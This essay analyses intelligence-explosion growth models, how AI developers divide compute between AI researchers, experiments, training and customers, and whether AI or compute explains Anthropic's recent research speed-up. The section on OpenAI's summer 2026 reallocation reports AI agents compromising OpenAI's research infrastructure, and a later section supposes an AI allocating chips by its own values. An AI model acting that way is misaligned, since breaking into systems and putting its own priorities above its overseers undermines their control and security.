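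### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli drew random values for the six inputs 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% figure describes draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading it as the chance of an intelligence explosion. Different reasonable choices would change the figure a lot. Using only the direct estimate of running costs, 1.17, would raise the efficiency return to 1.36. With the same spread of uncertainty, the share of draws in which that return exceeds 1 would rise from 56% to about 76%. Counting experimental compute as a research input would instead lower the return to 0.80, because research inputs would then have grown at 1.15 a year.

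The periods don't match either. The staff figures start in late 2022, while the data on running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025. Every draw also assumes the model is correct, so the 49% doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

The central estimate of the capability return, 3.45, is also well above the median draw of 2.01, mainly because the ranges for $k$ and σ extend much further below their baselines than above them.

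Tadepalli has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the weaker return, which held in 80% of draws. Both returns are divided by the growth of research labour, so an error in that figure can't change which of them is smaller. Tadepalli concludes that a government that wanted to prevent an explosion would find it easier to slow progress in efficiency than in capability. At the baseline, cutting the efficiency return by about 6% would bring it to the threshold, whereas capability could slow a great deal without making any difference.

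### Does the human share really shrink that fast?

There is little evidence on long tasks. Tadepalli fits $k$ to 96 tasks that METR timed people completing, but only 15 of them took more than four hours and the longest took 18.5 hours, while much of AI research consists of projects that last weeks or months. Lowering the cut-off for a "long" task from four hours to one reduces $k$ from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon automates 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%.

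That alone doesn't change the conclusion. With $k$ at 0.52 and everything else at its baseline, the capability return is still about 1.4. Setting only σ to zero also gives about 1.4. Making both changes lowers the return below 1, to about 0.5. The value of σ does, however, greatly affect the ceiling. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 at σ = 0 and more than 700,000 at σ = 0.83. Tadepalli acknowledges that nobody has estimated σ for research tasks.

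A bigger problem is that the model keeps the distribution of task lengths fixed while AI improves. Research tasks may get longer as the field uses up its quick projects. If their typical length doubled once for every two doublings of the horizon, the human share would shrink half as fast and the capability return would fall to about 1.7. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and they need little outside context. An AI that can do an eight-hour task of this kind may fail at a messier two-hour one, and the model doesn't account for that.

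Anthropic has data that would help. It has sorted its model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each. It publishes only totals, but these allow a rough check. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI did 1% of this work with no more than broad oversight from people in March 2026, and 26% in August. The human share fell by about a quarter in those five months. Tadepalli's baseline, which includes growing compute, implies a fall of about two thirds over the same period. Putting Anthropic's slower rate into the formula gives a capability return of about 0.96.

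The figure comes from one company over five months, and it counts work that AI did, which may lag well behind what it could do. The formula is also meant for long tasks, while the first quarter of the work that a company hands over may be mostly short tasks. So the comparison is weak evidence against 3.45, but it suggests that capability may be less safely above the threshold than it looks in the baseline.

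### Can cheap work stand in for good work?

Tadepalli built the model to avoid assuming that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, but the model still assumes this within each task. An AI that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a lower cost. Tadepalli admits this and considers the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

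For many tasks, substituting quantity for quality seems fine. A developer that can generate ten adequate pieces of code for the price of one, and test them all automatically, may not need a better programmer. The substitution works less well for choosing a research direction, because a hundred adequate suggestions may not include the one a great researcher would make, and testing them all would take the compute the developer was trying to save.

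Cunningham and colleagues also use an exchange rate between model quality and the quantity of inference compute. Older estimates imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute. Ten points would then be equivalent to about 4 to 20 times the compute. The estimate is out of date, and it combines results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Even if the rate were accurate on average, it could be badly wrong for the tasks that matter most.

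If quality matters more than the model allows, an explosion is probably more likely than Tadepalli's figures suggest. The model would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as just a more efficient human researcher. Tadepalli notes that it therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. The data may also miss some of this progress, because they track the cost of reaching a fixed score, not how far an AI system exceeds it.

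But the model also assumes that all automated tasks need the same amount of compute, including those AI has only just learned to do. The rising price of running the most advanced AI models suggests otherwise. Suppose that a new AI model can do research tasks that no earlier one could, but needs nine times as much compute per task. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it takes two years for those tasks to need as little compute as the older ones did at the start. Until then, doing the new tasks takes up a large part of the AI workforce.

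### Chips that do something other than think

In Tadepalli's model, chips are used only to run AI researchers. Training and experiments need no compute, and each improvement immediately becomes more AI labour. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper list shortages of inference compute, training compute and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming.

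The capability return is especially exposed to a shortage of training compute. Tadepalli's 46% comes from figures in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and treats software progress as something that would continue without new chips. But the formula that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use for their own forecasts makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute:

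$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. Taken literally, the formula implies that the horizon stops growing when compute does, which would make the capability return zero whatever the values of $k$ and σ. But the formula was used to forecast the effects of OpenAI's planned spending up to 2030, so it may not apply when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Still, the software share could be anywhere from zero to more than 46%, depending on how much past software progress relied on growing compute.

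Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the time for each cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Every explosion in Tadepalli's model becomes infinite in finite time because the loop has no delay. With a real delay, such as the months it takes to train a new model, progress could still grow faster than exponentially without ever becoming infinite.

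Experiments are the most serious omission, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If Whitfill and Wu's frontier-scale estimate is right and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, both returns could be far above 1 and research would still go no faster. Even if experiments matter less than that, they use chips that could otherwise run AI researchers. If a developer has enough chips for ten AI workforces but uses half of the chips for experiments, it can run only five workforces, and the most its researchers can do falls from 11 times the human-only rate to 6 times.

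## How would an AI developer divide its computing power, and how do developers divide it now?

A developer needs chips to run AI researchers and experiments, but also to train the next model, generate training data and serve customers. These uses compete because a chip can't serve customers and test a training method at the same time.

### The last chip should be worth the same everywhere

Suppose that each month a developer earns $2 million from the 1,000 chips that bring in the least from customers, and thinks using them for experiments instead would bring progress worth $3 million. It should move the chips. As it moves more, it has to turn away better-paying customers and has only weaker experiments left to run, so each transfer gains less. It should stop when one more chip would be worth the same in either use.

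The same rule covers any number of uses. Let $V$ be the total value of what the developer does with its chips, and $x_i$ the amount of compute in use $i$. At the best division, one more unit of compute adds the same value, $\mu$, wherever it goes:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i} = \mu$$

Multiplying both sides by $x_i/V$ turns the left-hand side into an elasticity, $\varepsilon_i$, which is the percentage gain in total value from 1% more compute in that use. It follows that

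$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\mu\, x_i}{V} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{x_i}{x_j} = \frac{\varepsilon_i}{\varepsilon_j}$$

Each use gets compute in proportion to its elasticity, so how a company divides its compute shows what it believes about returns. A company that uses nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs is acting as if 1% more experimenting were worth nine times as much as 1% more final training. If it has divided its chips well, one more chip would still be equally useful in either.

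The beliefs may be wrong, since nobody can reliably estimate the value of an experiment whose benefits arrive in a later model. Chips are also harder to reassign than the formula assumes. A final training run needs a huge number of connected chips for months, so a developer may have to choose between a whole run and none. And a company that has promised customers a certain level of service can't take away the chips that provide it whenever researchers want them for an experiment.

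### If AI researchers became ten times as efficient

Suppose a developer has 200 units of compute for research, and all its researchers are AIs. It uses 100 units to run them and 100 for experiments, which is the best split at the time. Then better software lets each unit of compute support ten times as much research labour, while experiments need as much compute as before. Should the developer now use more of its compute to run AI researchers, or less?

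A unit of compute now produces ten times as much thinking, which is a reason to devote more compute to it. But thinking has also become plentiful compared with experiments, so each additional unit of it is worth less. The elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiments, σ, determines which effect is stronger.

Let $N$ be the compute for AI researchers, $E$ the compute for experiments and $q$ the efficiency of the AI researchers, all equal to 1 at the start. With equal weights, the production function is

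$$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}(qN)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The last unit is worth the same in both uses when $E^{\rho-1} = q^{\rho}N^{\rho-1}$. Since $\rho = (\sigma-1)/\sigma$, this rearranges to

$$\frac{N}{E} = q^{\,\sigma-1}$$

A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore multiplies the ratio of AI researchers' compute to experimental compute by $10^{\sigma-1}$.

| σ | Ratio of AI researchers' compute to experimental compute | Experiments' share | Research speed-up if the split stays even | Speed-up at the best split |
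|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 91% | None | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 67% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 24% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 2.58 | 38 | 3% | 4.6 | 6.6 |

At σ = 0.7, the developer should move compute from its AI researchers to experiments, even though the researchers have just become ten times as efficient. The share of compute spent on experiments rises from half to two thirds. At σ = 1.5, it falls from half to about a quarter.

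The top and bottom rows roughly match the two estimates that Whitfill and Wu obtained from company data. Under one estimate, the developer would use nearly all its compute for experiments, and under the other, it would use nearly all of it for AI researchers. At σ = 0, efficient AI researchers speed up research only by freeing chips for experiments. They can do the same thinking as before with a tenth of the compute, and experiments use the rest.

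A developer that doesn't know σ would lose little by keeping an even split if the true value is between 0.7 and 1.5. With the best split, research would be only 8% faster at 0.7 and 10% faster at 1.5. The developer could lose more by acting on a wrong estimate. If it gave experiments just 24% of its computing power because it believed σ was 1.5, and the true value was 0.7, research would speed up only 1.5-fold instead of 2.6-fold.

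The result also depends on each experiment still needing the same amount of compute. If the same software improvement cut that amount to a tenth, the even split would remain best at any σ. If it cut the amount by a smaller factor, only the difference between the two gains would affect the best split.

AI work probably takes less computing power than it used to, relative to other computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If a developer started with an even split between AI work and experiments, this change should move the experiments' share of computing power to 54% at σ = 0.7, or to 43% at σ = 1.5.

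### Greenblatt's formula

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts numbers on the exponents in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The pace of AI research and development is roughly proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experimental compute})^{0.45}$$

Labour here means how fast the staff work. If every employee did everything four times as fast, with no change in compute, research would go about $4^{0.55} \approx 2.15$ times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which this speed-up wouldn't affect. Total AI progress would therefore go

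$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.15 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.77$$

times as fast, which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75. Doubling the pace of AI progress would take staff who worked about 5.3 times as fast.

The exponents are a judgement, and Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. A fourfold increase in labour would speed up research 2.6-fold if labour's exponent were 0.7, but only 1.5-fold if it were 0.3. The formula is Cobb–Douglas, with σ equal to 1, and Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

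Greenblatt distinguishes speeding up staff from adding more, because a company whose employees work four times as fast gains much more than one with four times as many employees. The same probably applies to AI, so a developer may get more research out of its chips by running fewer AI researchers at higher speed, if the extra speed doesn't take too much compute.

If AI did all the research, the formula implies that 55% of compute would go to AI researchers and 45% to experiments, even as the AI researchers became more efficient. Under the alternative exponents, AI researchers would get 70% or 30%.

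The formula can also be used to work out how much compute a developer should buy. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. When labour quadruples, Greenblatt's formula makes an extra unit of compute 2.15 times as valuable. If the price of compute and the value of research progress stay the same, the company should keep buying until its compute has quadrupled too. Research then goes four times as fast, rather than the 2.15 times that extra labour alone would give, so it is hard to tell how much of a speed-up is due to AI.

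### Train a new model, or run the one you have?

Training compute and inference compute are partly interchangeable. A developer can train a smaller model for longer, so that it matches a larger one but takes less compute to run. Suppose the usual method takes 10 units of training compute, while the longer method takes 20 and reduces the compute needed to run the model by 30%. If running the model would otherwise take 100 units, the longer training reduces the total from 110 to 90. If it would take only 20, the total rises from 30 to 34.

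Automated research strengthens the case for longer training because a company's own AI researchers would use the model heavily, in addition to its customers. Instead of training a better model, a developer can also give a model more time to reason about each problem. This makes sense for a few hard problems, but it takes a lot of computing power for millions of routine ones.

Rapid progress doesn't always favour more training, because a new model may be superseded before it makes up for the research lost while training it. Suppose AI does all the research, Greenblatt's formula holds, and a developer uses a fifth of its chips for three months to train a model that will make its AI researchers 30% more productive. Research is 20% slower during training, so the developer loses 5% of a year's progress. The new model then speeds research up by about 16%, which makes up the loss in roughly four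 months. If an even better model would be ready before then, the developer might do better to skip this one, at least as far as research is concerned.

GPT-5 may be an example of a developer training a model with less compute than it could have used. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch, a bigger run would have taken longer, and competition made OpenAI unwilling to wait. Epoch expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had learned to scale up post-training.

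### Most research compute doesn't go into the final run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a tenth of it, roughly $500 million, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, data generation and models that OpenAI never released.

At first this estimate covered one company in one year. Then two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with the estimated cost of training the models each company released.

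| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final training's share is small in all three cases, although OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. Under the allocation rule, OpenAI acted as if 1% more exploratory work were worth about nine times as much as 1% more final training. For MiniMax, the ratio is between three and four.

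Denain and Wu had to estimate the training costs from the number of calculations in each run, using assumptions about how efficiently the company used its chips and what it paid to rent them. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out the company's video models reduces the share to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes the research spending on those models.

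Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. Chips sit idle more during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or wait between runs, than during a final run, when engineers keep them busy. If a dollar spent on the final run bought twice as many calculations as a dollar spent on other research, a final run that took 10% of the spending would use about 18% of the calculations.

A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits that prediction, and Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, so it doesn't fit. Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion from three companies.

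These figures separate final runs from everything else, but they don't show how much of the remainder went to experiments and how much to running AI researchers, which matters for automated research. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of research spending between people, data, experimental compute and inference among the biggest unknowns in the field.

### Customers are taking a larger share

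OpenAI's cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its research spending was $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to be $9 billion in 2025, which suggests that research fell from about three quarters of its compute spending to just over half. These shares could be well off, because the figures come from different reports and one is a projection. But the rest of the bill seems to have grown about fourfold, while research spending didn't quite double.

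Anthropic's cloud bill rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion over the same period, and most of its compute spending in 2025 also went to research and training. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for chips and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

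Even at that pace, customers want more than developers can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Each chip that a developer keeps for research therefore now costs it more in lost sales.

That shifts the best division towards serving customers, though a developer may reasonably keep more compute for research if it expects faster research to win it far more customers later. Research compute can also keep growing while its share of the total falls. If total compute triples and the research share drops from 75% to 55%, research gets 2.2 times as much compute as before.

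### How much goes to AI researchers?

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how a developer divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly disclose their compute allocation, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, AI-driven research and development used about 12% of the company's research compute and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

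The allocation rule gives a rough way to interpret the 12%. Assume that it is all inference for AI researchers, that the other 88% counts as experiments, and that AI labour simply adds to human labour. If AI supplies a share $s$ of all research labour, 1% more AI labour raises the total by only $s$ per cent. Using Greenblatt's exponents, the best division satisfies

$$\frac{12}{88} = \frac{0.55\, s}{0.45}$$

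which gives $s \approx 0.11$. On these assumptions, Anthropic was dividing its compute as if AI supplied about a ninth of its research labour. Greenblatt's alternative exponents give anything from 6% to 32%.

The calculation would fail if the 12% also included experiments that AI agents had launched, or if Anthropic hadn't caught up with what its models could do. A single week may not be typical either. But the calculation does show that 12% is compatible with a formula that would eventually give AI researchers 55%, because they need fewer chips while people still do most of the thinking.

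Anthropic expects its figures to change if AI companies agree to slow development. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like these. That would help a great deal, because outsiders now have to rely on what each company chooses to publish.

OpenAI hasn't published a comparable share, but it has reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding inference. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.05% to 5% or from 0.5% to 50%. A rise to 50% would leave a much smaller share of research compute for experiments than a rise to 5%.

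OpenAI's spending per researcher is easier to interpret. In a chart that Willison (2026) describes, the median rose from near zero in February 2026 to more than $600 a day by mid-August. Epoch AI found in October that researchers' spending on agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. At $600 a day, spending over 250 working days comes to $150,000. Two more doublings would bring that to $600,000, about what a well-paid researcher might earn.

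OpenAI values this use at its prices for outside developers, so the chips probably cost it less. Spending also varies widely, with the 90th-percentile researcher spending over ten times as much as the median. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, suggests that a few people are comfortable running many agents at once while most use them sparingly. If so, the typical researcher's spending could keep rising for some time even if the models don't improve.

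It can't keep doubling every month for long, however. If AI researchers used 12% of a fixed stock of research compute and their use doubled monthly, they would take up half of it in just over two months. Until recently, a developer could give its staff all the agents they wanted with little effect on experiments. Once agents use a large part of the compute, each additional agent displaces other work whose loss the company would notice.

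Agents also create demand for experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since its data began in January 2025. We would expect this if labour and experiments were complements, because researchers who write code faster have more ideas ready to test. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over the same period, which could explain the record. The company expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

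Human attention can limit the value of inference too. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if inference compute grows much faster than human labour, each extra unit contributes less to research. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. A developer that doubled its agents without adding people to guide them might therefore get much less than twice the work, and under the allocation rule it would do better to use some of those chips for experiments.

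### Where the chips went when OpenAI restricted a model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to reallocate compute quickly. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During this period, much of the compute used by its most advanced models, the Astra class, went to testing the new safety and security measures.

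On 7 August, OpenAI added further restrictions because of early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Researchers could now run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

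These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips. For every 100 chips originally used in these workloads, Astra's allocation fell from roughly 25 to 10, while other models' allocation rose from 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and that staff described doing so. This is one company's account of one week, and other projects might have needed more chips that week anyway. Still, the speed of the change is good evidence that a large developer can put its chips to other uses within days.

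It is much weaker evidence that the restrictions did little harm to OpenAI's research. If OpenAI was dividing its chips well before 7 August, an extra chip was about as useful on Astra as on any other model, so moving the first few would have done almost no harm. But OpenAI moved more than half of Astra's chips, and the later ones were probably doing work that was harder to replace. A chip count doesn't measure how much useful research the moved chips supported afterward.

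The episode also doesn't show whether AI researchers can replace experiments. OpenAI moved chips from training one class of models to training others, so the type of work stayed much the same. OpenAI could have done this just as easily if σ were close to zero.

The episode shows that if a particular model or activity is restricted to slow AI development, developers will use the chips for the next best thing, which may also advance AI. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion and wants discussions about the pace of AI to cover what happens to compute that new controls free up.

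### Who decides?

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code was the largest category in January 2026. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share.

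Counting tokens probably understates the importance of planning, because a program can take thousands of lines while a decision to spend $500 million on a training run fits in a sentence. Agents can also influence decisions they don't make. If an agent reports that a training run is failing, or summarises ten experiments for a manager who reads only the summary, its judgement partly determines how the developer uses the chips next.

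People may not keep this role. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions with less human supervision. The Decoder reports that in the most extreme scenario Anthropic has described, AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace.

An AI that controlled the chips would still have to divide them, because a chip can't run an experiment and an AI researcher at the same time. Unlike a human manager, the AI would also need some of the chips for its own planning, so it would have to decide how long each decision was worth thinking about.

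An AI might divide chips better than people do, because it could follow thousands of experiments at once and move chips every minute instead of every week. In the invented example, though, replacing an even split with the best one sped up research by only 8% at σ = 0.7. The gain is much larger when a developer starts from a bad division or when labour and experiments are strong complements. At σ = 0, the whole 1.8-fold speed-up came from moving chips.

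An AI might also value the uses of computing power differently from human managers. If it cared only about the speed of research, it would serve customers only to help pay for more chips. Human managers make a similar trade when they give up profit from customers to keep chips for research.

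## How much of the recent speed-up comes from AI and how much from computing power?

When AI makes a company's researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more chips too. Research then speeds up for both reasons, and the overall speed doesn't show how much each contributed. This became a practical dispute about Anthropic in November 2026, after METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, spent eleven weeks studying how fast the company was improving its models.

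### What METR found at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Claude for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

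Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of not helping other developers go faster. Readers can partly check the benchmark analysis but must take much of the rest on trust.

Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite benchmark score, METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that adding the latest of the models Anthropic uses only internally raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

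The interval understates the uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later improvement look larger.

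Most of the team still judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though they said 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. This judgement also draws on the evidence Anthropic removed, so the public figures are a poor guide to how well supported it is.

METR's estimate of the cause is even less certain. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

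METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent speed-up. But a company could sharply increase its compute for experiments while its training compute kept growing at the same rate. METR's only published finding about experimental compute is a forecast that it won't be a significant bottleneck over the next year.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli, whose growth model separates efficiency from capability, replied to METR on 28 November. He argues that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once the calculation includes the extra experiments a more productive research team would run.

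Under Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experimental compute 0.45, a company whose researchers become $K$ times as productive should use $K$ times as much experimental compute as well, provided its price stays the same. The pace of research then rises by a factor of

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this increase and compute 45%. Tadepalli splits METR's 80% in the same proportions, so AI gets $0.55 \times 80\% = 44\%$ and compute gets 36%. Other causes account for the remaining 20%. If research is going twice as fast, then

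$$2^{0.44} \times 2^{0.36} \times 2^{0.20} \approx 1.36 \times 1.28 \times 1.15 \approx 2$$

AI's direct help makes research 36% faster, the extra compute makes it another 28% faster, and the other causes add 15%. "Extra" means beyond the growth that Anthropic would have had anyway. Its compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and that growth contributed to the old rate of progress.

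Some of what Anthropic's employees told METR fits this explanation. According to Brinsa, one employee said that colleagues often used to leave an idea untested if coding it would take a day or two, and that with AI's help they now test many more ideas. If AI removes the work of coding experiments but the experiments still have to be run, demand for chips will rise.

However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, because the company hasn't published how its experimental compute has grown. Anthropic's total spending is consistent with the argument. It spent more on chips and infrastructure between July and September 2026 than on cloud computing in all of 2025, so its spending seems to have grown faster in 2026 than in the year before. But it also had far more customers to serve, so research may have received only a small part of the increase.

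### How well does the result hold up?

The calculation assumes that the last chip costs the same however many Anthropic uses. In practice, the company has to outbid other buyers or take chips away from training and customers, and each further transfer costs it more. Suppose every doubling of experimental compute multiplies the cost of the next unit by $2^{\eta}$. Under Greenblatt's formula, that unit is worth $(K/C)^{0.55}$ times as much as before the acceleration, so the company stops adding compute when

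$$\left(\frac{K}{C}\right)^{0.55} = C^{\eta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C = K^{\,0.55/(0.55+\eta)}$$

where $C$ is measured relative to its old level. AI's share of the credit that it divides with compute becomes $(0.55+\eta)/(1+\eta)$, and multiplying by METR's 80% gives its share of the whole acceleration.

| Cost of the next unit after each doubling of compute | Increase in compute if AI doubles labour productivity | AI's share of the credit it divides with compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
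|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 55% | 44% |
| 15% higher | 66% | 63% | 50% |
| 50% higher | 40% | 72% | 57% |
| Twice as high | 28% | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 23% | 81% | 64% |

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the reply, reports Tadepalli's own version of this test, in which AI reaches 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The table matches this result only for the credit split between AI and compute. A much smaller rise, about 15% per doubling, is enough to bring AI back to half of the whole acceleration.

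A rise of that size seems quite likely, given how sharply chip rental prices went up in early 2026. So Tadepalli is probably right that compute accounts for a substantial share of the speed-up, but the claim that AI's share is below half could easily be wrong.

The result would be more robust if labour and compute were complements. A company would then pay more to stop its researchers running short of experiments. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share stays below 75% in this case, even if the cost quadruples with each doubling.

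Alternatively, Anthropic may not have been able to move compute to its researchers quickly enough. If AI doubled their productivity, the best response at a constant cost would be to double experimental compute. AI would get 80% of the divided credit only if compute had risen by less than about 24%, which is under a third of that adjustment, measured in doublings. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe a year into the acceleration, because how to allocate compute is one of a leading developer's main decisions. OpenAI's ability to redirect chips within days in August also counts against a long delay. Still, AI's share of the whole falls below half only if compute rose by at least 66%, which is most of the adjustment.

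AI's share of the total also depends on the weight given to labour. At a constant cost, the share is 80% of that weight. A weight of 0.9 would give AI 72%, but Tadepalli considers it implausible because Epoch AI's estimates suggest that developers spend less on staff than on research compute. If spending reflects what each input contributes, labour's weight is probably below 0.55. The weight of a third that Ho and Whitfill took from research spending would reduce AI's share to about 27%, while Greenblatt's higher alternative of 0.7 would raise it to 56%.

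Across these tests, AI's direct share ranges from about a quarter to two thirds, but all of them start from METR's 80% figure, which is a guess.

### What prompted the extra compute?

METR and Tadepalli may be answering different questions. Suppose the 44%, 36% and 20% split is right and research is twice as fast as before. If Anthropic's researchers lost their AI assistance but kept the extra chips, research would slow to about 1.47 times the old pace. If Anthropic had never had the assistance, it wouldn't have bought those chips for this purpose either, and the pace would be 1.15 times the old one.

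Crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration is reasonable as an explanation of why it happened, because the extra experiments became worth running only once AI could help with them. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted this way. But the 80% figure is misleading as a guide to what would happen if the supply of chips changed. With AI assistance and no extra experimental compute, research would go about 1.56 times as fast as before, so a cap that removed the extra compute would remove more than two fifths of the acceleration. The cap would work equally well whatever Anthropic's reason for buying the chips. Tadepalli therefore thinks the result favours rules that restrict research compute.

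Anthropic might also have bought some of the chips because its revenue was growing quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. A company whose income rises that fast might run many more experiments even if AI did nothing for its researchers, because sales of AI to customers would pay for the chips.

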